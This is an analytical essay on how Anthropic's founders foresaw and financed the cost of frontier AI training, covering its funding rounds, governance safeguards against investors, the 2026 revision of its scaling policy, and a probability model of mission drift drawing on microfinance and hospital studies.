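| Jack Clark | thanked for help | thanked for comments | co-author |

Anthropic's founders also knew things from experience that weren't in any paper, and that OpenAI's founders would have had to guess at in 2015. Amodei writes on his website that he led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, so he presumably knew how much the experiments and staff had cost as well as the final training runs. He was also at OpenAI when its leaders concluded that donations couldn't pay for their plans and took Microsoft's first $1 billion.

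### The first two rounds

Anthropic (2021) announced on 28 May 2021 that it had raised $124 million in its first funding round. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former Google CEO Eric Schmidt. Anthropic said it would spend the money on "computationally-intensive research to develop large-scale AI systems" that people could steer and understand. The announcement listed GPT-3, Scaling Laws and AI & Compute among the team's earlier work, so the founders were offering their knowledge of scaling as a reason to invest.

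Eleven months later, Anthropic raised nearly five times as much. SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) dates the second round to 29 April 2022. Anthropic wanted this money for "large-scale experimental infrastructure" to study the safety of models that need a lot of computing. It had about 40 staff at the time, so the round came to about $14.5 million per employee, which makes little sense unless much of the money was for computers.

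Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the second round. Anthropic didn't say how much of the $580 million came from him and FTX, though the usual figure is $500 million. FTX went bankrupt that November, which left its creditors with a large stake in Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1*, published by Augment, a marketplace for private shares, puts the stake at roughly 8% and reports a sale to institutional buyers for $884 million in 2024. (Augment dates FTX's investment to 2021, which doesn't fit the announcement.) Even founders who chose their investors carefully couldn't be sure who would end up owning the shares.

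The two rounds came to $704 million. Suppose Anthropic had spent half of that on computing and, like OpenAI in 2024, a tenth of its computing budget on final runs:

- First round: $124 million × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ $6 million, a little more than GPT-3's rental cost
- Both rounds: $704 million × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ $35 million, about half of GPT-4's rental cost

If costs grew 2.5-fold a year from GPT-3's $4.7 million, a frontier run would have passed $35 million in about August 2022, four months after the second round. The founders didn't know that growth rate, but they knew costs were rising quickly. They must have expected to raise more money soon if they meant to stay close to the frontier.

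### Why a company

Daniela and Dario Amodei explained their choice of legal form in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), released between the two rounds. Daniela said they had researched the options at length and chose a public benefit corporation mainly for its flexibility. She said Anthropic could do research now and sell products "down the road for revenue purposes", and shareholders couldn't sue it for putting the mission ahead of their returns. Dario thought the legal details probably mattered less than making clear to investors and staff what they should expect.

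When asked about their choice of legal structure, neither Daniela nor Dario compared it with a nonprofit, and Daniela contrasted it only with an ordinary company. But their reasons for not starting a charity are fairly easy to infer from the rest of the interview. Daniela described training large models as "almost prohibitively expensive" and wanted governments to subsidise academic safety research for that reason. Dario didn't think enlarging existing language models would be enough to produce general intelligence. He expected researchers to add new methods and then have to scale up the result "massively as well". Given these beliefs, and having seen OpenAI outgrow its donors, they had little reason to rely on donations again.

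Daniela somewhat overstated how much the legal form would protect the mission. She said that public benefit would take priority if it ever conflicted with profit. Delaware law only requires directors to balance the two, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Directors may put the mission first, but the legal form doesn't require them to.

### What was still uncertain

In 2021 the founders could not have known how much money they would need. The table estimates the cost of a final training run in 2025 under four assumptions, starting from GPT-3's $4.7 million run. The last column multiplies each estimate by five, Cotra's ratio of a whole project's cost to the cost of its final run.

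| Growth in the cost of a run after 2020 | Final run in 2025 | Whole project |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.7 million | $24 million |
| Doubles every year | $150 million | $750 million |
| Cotra's forecast | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Carey's slower rate, corrected | $38 billion | $190 billion |

The bottom row looked implausible by 2021 because GPT-3 had cost less than AlphaGo Zero. The other three rows still range from $24 million to $5 billion.

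That uncertainty mattered less than it seems for the choice between a charity and a company. On these assumptions, if the price of a run grew by more than about 42% a year, one frontier project in 2025 would have cost more than the total of $137 million in cash that donors gave OpenAI. Someone who couldn't tell whether the project would cost $500 million or $5 billion could still be fairly confident that donors wouldn't pay for it.

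Timing was harder to predict because it depended on competitors. They had been slow to copy GPT-3, so a founder might reasonably have hoped for several years with little competition. But on the podcast in March 2022, Dario said of large models, "It seems like everyone has one nowadays," and listed examples from DeepMind, Google, China, South Korea and Israel.

The founders knew least about revenue. GPT-3 had barely reached outside users, and neither of Anthropic's first two funding announcements mentions customers. In the first, Dario Amodei expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term". The founders published no revenue forecast in 2021. They were relying on investors to pay for several years of research, and then on either customers or more investors.

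### The numbers of 2023

In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic expected the compute used to train the largest models to grow about a thousandfold in five years, or fourfold a year. It didn't say what this would cost. With that growth in compute, if price-performance improved by 32% a year, the cost of a training run would rise from GPT-4's $79 million in 2023 to about $20 billion in 2028.

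An investor document that TechCrunch obtained the next month did include costs. According to TechCrunch's report, quoted in Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, Anthropic wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years. It planned a model called "Claude-Next", ten times more capable than the best AI of the time, which would require spending $1 billion over 18 months. AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) gives the same amounts.

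The amount in the pitch to investors was about right, as Anthropic's operating costs came to about $4 billion over 2023 and 2024 combined. Two years after starting the company, its founders could forecast its spending quite well. A pitch isn't a neutral forecast, though, since a company may ask for more than it needs or promise more than it can build.

The funding round that this document was meant to sell raised $450 million. Orrick, the law firm that advised Anthropic, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Research* (2023) that the venture capital firm Spark Capital led the round and that Google and the investment arms of Salesforce and Zoom took part. Anthropic gave Yasmin Razavi, a partner at Spark, a seat on its board. It now planned to expand its products as well as its research.

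### What Anthropic had raised and earned by late 2026

The Financial Express article *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash* (2026) lists revenue and operating losses from the prospectus. Adding the two gives total operating costs.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Operating costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $551 million | $592 million |
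| 2024 | $386 million | $3.0 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $8.1 billion | $12.6 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.7 billion | $17.0 billion |

*Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) cites the newest revenue figure, $33.2 billion for the nine months to 30 September 2026, from an updated prospectus. American rules require audited accounts in a prospectus for full years but not for part of a year, so both 2026 figures are presumably unaudited.

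*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports the much bigger loss that made the headlines, a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. About $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge on notes Anthropic had issued that investors could convert into shares. When Anthropic's valuation rose, so did the recorded value of what it owed them. Anthropic paid no cash for this charge, so the net loss is a poor measure of training costs.

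Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. That included a last private round of $65 billion, which valued the company at just under $1 trillion, according to The Decoder's *Claude maker Anthropic files for IPO with the SEC*. Its IPO in November raised a record $81.3 billion. Anthropic received about $79.4 billion of that and existing shareholders received the rest, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Together with the earlier $141 billion, Anthropic's share of the IPO brings the total it has raised to about $220 billion, more than 300 times what its first two rounds brought in.

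Most of this money is unspent, so the total overstates what Anthropic has needed so far. The operating losses in the table add up to $12.3 billion, including $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit. That is roughly a hundred times the first round, and it is a better estimate of how much outside money it took to keep a frontier lab going until its revenue nearly covered its costs. The unspent money is still useful, because suppliers are unlikely to sign contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars with a company that has no savings.

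The founders were also lucky with revenue, or at least they got a result nobody could have counted on in 2021. Anthropic's revenue was only $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025. If its revenue had come a year later and its spending had stayed the same, it would have lost $15.8 billion in the first half of 2026 instead of $0.7 billion. In practice, it would have had to cut its research or ask investors for much more money, probably on worse terms.

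### Safety research without frontier models

Some people who wanted to work on AI safety in 2021 did not need this much money. Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), two nonprofits in Berkeley, California, started that year. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked on safety at OpenAI and left around the same time as Anthropic's founders.

ARC began with theory, including how to get a model's answers to reflect the information it contains. Redwood ran experiments on small language models that others had already trained, such as teaching one to avoid describing injuries. Neither trained frontier models, and both relied on donations. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Cotra worked, gave Redwood roughly $10 million in each of its first two years. Anthropic raised about twelve times that yearly amount in its first funding round.

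Anthropic's founders could have foreseen huge costs because they had decided to build models close to the frontier. That decision, rather than the decision to work on safety, committed them to those costs.

In the podcast, both Amodeis argued for doing so, mainly on the grounds that new problems appear as models grow, sometimes suddenly. Dario Amodei's example was three-digit addition. A model with five billion parameters always got the sum wrong, while one with a hundred billion got it right 70% or 80% of the time, even though the loss had fallen smoothly in between. Daniela Amodei added that small models give incoherent answers when they lack the relevant information, while larger ones can give a false answer and keep defending it. If dangerous behaviour can appear in the same way, researchers who study only small models may never see it. They also won't find out whether their remedies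 still work on large ones.

Critics reply that this explains why somebody needs access to large models but doesn't show that every safety group has to train them. Amodei partly conceded this. He described some safety work as requiring "building or having access to large models", and thought universities could do some research on models' inner workings without either. ARC's later work supported the critics' case. Its staff tested GPT-4 and Claude for dangerous abilities before their release, using access that OpenAI and Anthropic gave them.

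But the lab that owns a model can withdraw access, limit what testers may examine, or ignore what they find. Outsiders also usually can't change how a frontier model is trained, and Anthropic's founders wanted to experiment with training methods. Their argument is fairly strong for this kind of research.

This is a weaker argument for staying near the frontier indefinitely. Amodei said Anthropic shouldn't race ahead or build models far larger than anyone else's, but he wanted to do safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". That goal ties a lab's budget to whatever its richest competitors decide to spend. It also adds another competitor, and critics worry that this pushes the others to go faster.

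Staying slightly behind the frontier doesn't help much with the cost. Suppose a lab trains a model as large as the one the leader trained a year earlier. Frontier costs grow 2.4-fold a year and a dollar buys 32% more computing each year, so the lab pays 1 ÷ (2.4 × 1.32), or about a third of what the leader pays now. At the same growth rate, the lab's bill reaches the leader's current bill after about 16 months. A two-year lag cuts the bill to a tenth and postpones it by just over two and a half years. To live on donations, Anthropic would have had to fall further behind every year or stop training large models.

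The founders could have trained one or two large models with the first $704 million, published what they learned, and then worked on other labs' models. Whether that would have made AI safer depends on how much influence a frontier lab has over its competitors. The Amodeis hoped to set a good example and help establish norms for the field. OpenAI's Charter had made a similar argument for being at the cutting edge.

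### Protection against investors

Because the founders expected to depend on investors, they limited investors' power in advance and added further limits as they raised more.

| Date | Safeguard | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Public benefit corporation | lets directors put the mission ahead of shareholders' returns |
| 2023 | Long-Term Benefit Trust | lets trustees without a financial stake elect some directors, and later most of them |
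| 2026 prospectus | Class F share | gives the seven founders 50.1% of votes on general matters |
| 2026 prospectus | Class N shares | give strategic business partners no general vote |

The legal form was the only one of these in place when the first investors arrived. The trust followed in the year that Anthropic turned to venture capital and large technology companies. It holds special Class T shares, which carry the right to elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan for the trust to elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three.

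The trust addresses a weakness of the 2021 arrangement. Directors of a public benefit corporation can refuse a profitable but dangerous project, but shareholders normally choose the directors and can replace those who refuse too often. Investors can't do that by themselves if the trust picks a majority of the directors. Under the original design, however, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without its trustees' consent.

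According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), Anthropic had five classes of stock by the time it sold shares to the public, and only one was for sale. Public investors get one vote per share, but together they have less than half the votes on general matters. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) adds that once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow any takeover of the board.

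These protections are much stronger than OpenAI's cap on returns, but they still leave the founders a lot of discretion. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, but it can elect and remove directors who could. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees side with them. He also sees the trust as a competent governance body rather than one devoted to AI safety.

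The founders have money at stake too. Each holds between 241 million and 245 million ordinary shares, counting certain stock options, according to Financial Express, which cites the prospectus. At the offer price of $83, each founder's holding is worth about $20 billion before the cost of exercising any options. The trustees have no such stake, which is a good reason for them to have the final say.

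Voting rules also can't protect Anthropic from every kind of financial pressure. In 2021 the founders could write rules about who would elect the board, but no rule could reduce the company's need for money. A cloud company with no vote can still refuse to supply more chips, and an investor with no vote can decline to join the next round.

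## How much risk of drift founders should have priced in

Founders can learn little about the risk to their mission from a forecast that their lab will need billions unless they also know how much more likely drift becomes once the money arrives. Anthropic's founders evidently thought the risk was real, because they kept adding limits on investors' power. But neither they nor OpenAI's founders seem to have quantified it.

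### From needing capital to losing the mission

Let C be the event that a lab needs large amounts of outside capital, and D the event that its mission drifts. The total chance of drift combines the case with the capital and the case without it:

P(D) = P(C) × P(D|C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(D|not C)

P(D|C) is the chance of drift if the lab needs the capital, and P(D|not C) is the chance if it doesn't. Suppose they are 0.50 and 0.15. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either for AI labs. The values of P(C) in the table are also illustrative, but they could represent what a careful founder of a frontier lab might have believed in 2015, 2018 and 2021.

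| P(C) | Drift with capital | Drift without capital | P(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.150 | 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.105 | about 0.26 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.400 | 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.030 | 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475 | 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.008 | about 0.48 |

Going from the top row to the bottom one means going from thinking that outside capital is unlikely to being nearly sure of it. The risk of drift rises by 23 percentage points. Going from 0.80 to 0.95 adds only five. The formula can also be written as:

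P(D) = P(D|not C) + P(C) × [P(D|C) − P(D|not C)]

A better cost forecast changes only P(C), so it changes the total risk of drift by the change in P(C) times the gap between the two conditional probabilities. In the example, P(C) rises by 0.65 and the gap is 0.35, so the total rises by about 23 percentage points. The same improvement in foresight would add about 46 points if the gap were 0.70, but only about three if it were 0.05, which would hardly justify the effort of forecasting.

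The calculation also assumes that capital causes the gap. Labs that need billions probably have more ambitious founders and tougher competitors than labs that don't, and either of those could cause drift on its own. A simple comparison of the two kinds of lab would include that drift in the estimated effect of capital.

### Nonprofits that took investors

There are too few AI labs for a statistical comparison, but there is good data on microfinance, the business of making small loans to poor people. Most of the early lenders were charities living on grants. Since a Bolivian one became a bank in 1992, dozens of others have become companies with shareholders, for reasons similar to those of AI labs. *From NGOs to banks* (D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate that reaching the world's poor would take $30 billion a year, far more than donors were likely to give.

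In microfinance, "mission drift" means moving away from poor customers. Researchers rarely know how poor the borrowers are, so they track the share of borrowers who are women and the average loan size, because poorer people borrow less.

*Institutional transformation and mission drift in microfinance* (Wagenaar, 2012) used data on 1,558 lenders in 102 countries from 1996 to 2010. Of the 59 charities among them that had changed their legal form, 43 became for-profit and 16 stayed nonprofit. The study is unusually useful because those 16 went through a similar reorganisation without acquiring a profit motive.

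| | Average loan as a share of national income per head | Women among borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Charities | 34% | 77% |
| Changed form, stayed nonprofit | 40% | 72% |
| Changed form, became for-profit | 51% | 73% |

After allowing for size, age and other differences, Wagenaar found that the lenders that became for-profit made significantly larger loans than ordinary charities, while those that stayed nonprofit did not. She got the same result when she compared only the lenders that had changed form, before and after the change. The results for women are less clear. Their share fell after a change of form, but in that smaller group it made no detectable difference whether the lender had become for-profit. The 16 lenders that stayed nonprofit are also a small comparison group, and they may have stayed nonprofit because they cared more about the mission.

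D'Espallier and colleagues followed 66 lenders that changed from charities to shareholder-owned companies. The average loan rose from $566 to $1,368, with a jump in the year of the change and the year after. That looks like drift, but borrowers also gained from lower interest rates. The lenders' income per dollar lent, which roughly tracks the interest rate, fell from 39.5% to 33.6%, and the researchers attribute 3.9 percentage points of the fall to the change of ownership.

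They concluded only that drift "cannot be ruled out". A lender could have added richer customers while keeping the poor ones, or lent more to people who had repaid earlier loans. The study had no control group. All but five of the 66 lenders were also regulated, so it is hard to separate what shareholders wanted from what regulators required. D'Espallier and colleagues add that competition from new lenders and ordinary banks helped push charities to change form.

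Women's World Banking, which had been tracking such lenders since 2002, compared about 25 of them with similar charities. According to D'Espallier and colleagues, that study found larger loans and a smaller share of women among the lenders that had changed. By contrast, Wagenaar describes a study of 124 lenders in which the more profitable ones served the poor no less than the others, but the older and larger ones served them less. If growth and age cause drift by themselves, part of the risk belongs in P(D|not C).

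The evidence from hospitals is more reassuring. A 2014 JAMA study compared 237 American hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 that did not. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn't mean lower quality, study finds* reports that profit margins rose by 2.2% at the hospitals that converted and 0.4% at the others. Quality of care and access for poor or minority patients did not appear to suffer, according to Harvard Gazette's *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014). Ashish Jha, the study's senior author, called the focus on for-profit status "a distraction".

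Investor ownership looks worse when for-profit and nonprofit hospitals are compared at a single point in time. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals said that staffing was unsafe, compared with 54% at nonprofits. But this kind of comparison can't show whether ownership caused the difference. The JAMA study is better evidence of that because it followed hospitals through the change in ownership, though only for two years afterwards.

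So the gap seems to be positive in microfinance, at least for loan size, and close to zero for the hospital outcomes that the JAMA team measured. We can't get a number for the formula from either literature, because these studies report average changes and don't count how many organisations drifted.

There are speculative reasons to expect a bigger gap at AI labs. A hospital has paying patients from the start, while a frontier lab may depend on investors for years before customers cover its costs. Drift is also harder to detect at a lab, because the aim of making AI safe has no measure equivalent to average loan size in microfinance.

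### Anthropic's pause pledge and OpenAI's cap

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. It described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if necessary.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits Anthropic to delaying a highly capable model for safety's sake if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if all its relevant competitors can make a strong safety case and Anthropic has yet to match them.

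Anthropic's reason was that the overall risk depends on every developer. If it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a second reason, that governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth.

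Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, took significant responsibility for it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. He accepted that Anthropic was at fault if people had thought the pledge was binding. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic employees had explicitly called the pledge a commitment and invited people to hold the company to it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also treats the change as going back on earlier promises.

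Williams and Freund are more forgiving in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research group GovAI. They note that the first policy already had an escape clause for extreme emergencies, and that the second version extended it to cases where a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They think dropping the pledge to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they would rather a company admit its limits than leave in place a promise it won't follow.

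It's debatable whether this counts as drift. Anthropic weakened a promise about the future, and Williams and Freund stress that the company did not lower any existing protection. Drift, as defined, requires a lasting change in conduct, which would show only when Anthropic released a model that the old policy would have stopped.

It is even harder to show that capital was the cause. Anthropic cited competitors, not investors, as its reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. A frontier lab funded by one very rich donor instead of investors would face the same problem.

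Still, Anthropic concedes in the policy that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and a company that owes investors a return has more to lose from a pause. The case would be much stronger with evidence that investors had objected to the pledge, or that a pause would have breached a supply contract, but the published explanations contain no such evidence.

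OpenAI's leaders said they restructured because they needed capital. That explanation is credible, but people disagree about whether the result is drift. If the founding purpose was that OpenAI should not exist for anyone's private gain, as its founding documents put it, then the 2025 decision to let shareholders keep profits without a cap was a clear departure. If the purpose was to make advanced AI benefit everyone, the legal form is only a means, and whether OpenAI has drifted depends on how it uses that form.

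Google's lapsed promise to keep DeepMind's AI out of military use may be a third instance. TIME suggested that Hassabis's need for computers weakened his bargaining position. That is the most direct link between compute and a lost safeguard in these cases, but it is a journalist's interpretation of one relationship.

These cases can't be used to fill in the formula, because all three labs depended on somebody else's money or computers. No frontier lab runs on donations, so there is no case to show how often the mission would drift without that dependence.

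### Reading old emails with the answer in hand

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003) reprints the standard experiments on this hindsight bias, which date from 1975.

In the first experiment, students in Israel read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group saw four possible outcomes and estimated the probability of each. Four other groups read the same account with an extra sentence giving one of the outcomes as true, so most of them received false information. Fischhoff tested 24 such reports across four events. All of them raised the probability that students gave to the reported outcome, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Among English-speaking students, those told no outcome gave a British victory a 34% probability,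 and those told that the British had won gave it 57%.

In the second experiment, 80 students learned an outcome and then had to answer as if they hadn't. They still rated it 9.2 points higher than students who hadn't learned it. In the third, 94 students guessed how others who didn't know the outcome had answered, and those who knew it themselves guessed 8.7 points too high.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. According to the account, British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students given no outcome rated the relevance of this statement 4.3 on a seven-point scale. Those who thought the British had won rated it 5.8, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1.

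Hindsight bias may be less dependable than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a replication database entry, lists three attempts to repeat the original study and classes two as failures. The successful one repeated the study's second experiment with 890 people. People may also be able to correct for the bias if asked. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who first judged an outcome in hindsight gave it 59% on average, then lowered that to 49% when the researchers asked for a judgement in foresight.

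Hindsight could easily mislead a reader of OpenAI's archive. In an email of February 2016, Sutskever wrote that the field lacked key ideas, and added in brackets that computers might be too slow. Anyone who knows that OpenAI later needed billions of dollars will notice the remark about computers. If progress had instead come from clever algorithms on cheap machines, the same reader would quote the remark about ideas as proof of his foresight. The lawsuit adds to the problem, because both sides chose which emails to release.

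Later recollections deserve even more caution, because people's memories of their own forecasts can shift towards what happened. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found this shift even though participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable after learning them, the reverse of the usual effect. Amodei's account of what he believed about scaling in 2017, Hassabis's reasons for selling DeepMind and Brockman's story about the Dota bot are all recollections from 2026.

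A fairer method gives most weight to evidence that nobody could change afterwards, such as budgets and dated forecasts, and counts wrong forecasts as well as right ones. By this method, Sutskever's July 2017 email contains one forecast of the right order of magnitude and several bad ones. OpenAI's 2016 accounts, in which salaries far exceeded cloud computing costs, are better evidence of what its founders expected than any sentence picked out of an email.

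In the illustrative formula, a hindsight error of 10.8 points in P(C) moves P(D) by less than four points, because the error is multiplied by the gap of 0.35. The same error in P(D|C) would add almost nine points if P(C) were 0.80. A critic who has watched OpenAI abandon its cap may therefore make a bigger mistake in judging how likely investors were to change a lab than in judging how likely the lab was to need them.

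### Objections to pricing drift by cost

One objection is that the founders didn't need a cost forecast, because anyone competing with Google obviously needs a lot of money. Musk came closest to this view when he based OpenAI's billion-dollar target on its rivals' spending.

At the rate Karpathy estimated for DeepMind in 2016, about $250 million a year excluding compute, all the cash donors ever gave OpenAI would have lasted less than seven months. If a founder had already set P(C) at 0.60 because of rivalry alone, raising it to 0.80 on the compute evidence would have added only seven percentage points to the risk of drift.

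OpenAI's founders looked at Google in 2015 and concluded that a billion dollars in donations would be enough to compete. To see why it wouldn't be, they had to know whether Google's advantage came mostly from well-paid researchers or from 100,000 chips. They also couldn't have inferred from a rival's wealth when their own costs would rise.

A second objection is that labs can drift without investors, through competition for staff, pressure from rivals or their leaders' ambition. Anthropic, for example, blames competitors for its own policy change. In microfinance, researchers usually assumed that managers and providers of capital caused drift, until *The Commercialization of the Microfinance Industry* (2017) asked whether loan officers might drift on their own.

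This objection makes a new lab look riskier but makes the cost forecast less important. If P(D|not C) is 0.35 instead of 0.15, the three values of P(D) become 0.40, 0.47 and 0.49, so near-perfect foresight about cost raises P(D) by only about ten percentage points.

The causes are hard to separate, though. Investors' money pays the salaries that labs use to compete for staff, and shares can make an ambitious executive rich. A charity couldn't have given Brockman a stake worth $30 billion, even if he had wanted to be rich while working there. So some of the drift that seems to come from ambition or competition for staff wouldn't happen without outside capital, and it belongs in P(D|C).

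A third objection is that governance can reduce a risk that founders foresee, so they needn't count it in full. Anthropic's safeguards against investors rest on this idea. If they reduced P(D|C) from 0.50 to 0.30, a founder who was 95% sure of needing capital would estimate a total risk of 0.29, slightly above the 0.26 estimated by a founder who thought needing capital was unlikely. On this view, foreseeing the need early helps mainly by giving founders time to write the rules while they still have bargaining power.

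It is unclear how much credit the safeguards deserve. OpenAI's cap on returns lasted from 2019 to 2025. Anthropic's trust is still in place, but it did not preserve the pause pledge. Under the current policy, the board approves any changes in consultation with the trust. If Anthropic followed the same procedure in February 2026, outsiders can't tell whether the trustees agreed with the change or couldn't prevent it.

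The trust did gain a new power under version 3.0. According to Williams and Freund, it must now approve any risk report in which Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks that other developers' models already pose. A founder could reasonably give safeguards like these some weight, but until they have stopped a profitable decision, it would be unwise to assume that they remove most of the risk of drift.

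The last objection is that founders should have left a margin for the bill even if they couldn't foresee its size. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, whom Fischhoff quotes, similarly concluded from Pearl Harbor that planners must "accept the fact of uncertainty and learn to live with it".

The objection is right, and a rough calculation shows how large the margin should have been in 2015. Evidence from that year suggested that a lab's research compute might cost $2 million to $76 million in 2023, with a midpoint of about $12 million on a logarithmic scale. A $1 billion pledge spread over ten years allows $100 million a year. Suppose the founder thought there was an even chance that the midpoint was off by more than a factor of ten in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve on that scale, the chance that compute alone would cost more than $100 million is about 27%.

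So a founder whose best guess of the cost was an eighth of what donors could pay should still have put P(C) at roughly 0.30. If that estimate already includes the unlikely expensive outcomes, adding a separate margin would count the same uncertainty twice. A founder in 2015 with a best guess of $12 million would have been wrong to treat the need for investors as negligible.

### When the risk should stop a founder

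Whether any of these risks is too high depends on what a drifted lab would do to the world. Let B be the good that a lab does if it keeps to its mission, and H the harm if it drifts, both compared with whatever the founders would have done instead. With p as the chance of drift, founding the lab is worthwhile if:

(1 − p) × B > p × H, or p < B ÷ (B + H)

| Harm compared with benefit | Highest acceptable risk | P(D) = 0.26 | P(D) = 0.43 | P(D) = 0.48 |
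|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 0.67 | found | found | found |
| Equal | 0.50 | found | found | found |
| Twice as large | 0.33 | found | don't | don't |
| Three times as large | 0.25 | don't | don't | don't |

In this example, knowing compute costs in advance would change a founder's decision only if the harm were between about 1.1 and 2.9 times the benefit.

Reasonable people's estimates of the harm differ by more than that. Someone who thinks a drifted lab only does what other AI companies would have done anyway will put H close to zero. Critics who think each extra competitor speeds up a dangerous race will put H far above B. They may also think a lab does some of this harm even if it never drifts, which lowers B and could by itself rule out the project.

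The founders could also have lowered P(C) by choosing a different plan. For a safety group that trains no frontier models, P(C) might be 0.05, which gives a total risk of 0.17 with the original inputs. Such a group would have to give up research that requires training those models. On these numbers, founders who chose to train frontier models in 2021 were accepting roughly 30 more percentage points of risk to do that research and, they hoped, to influence their competitors.
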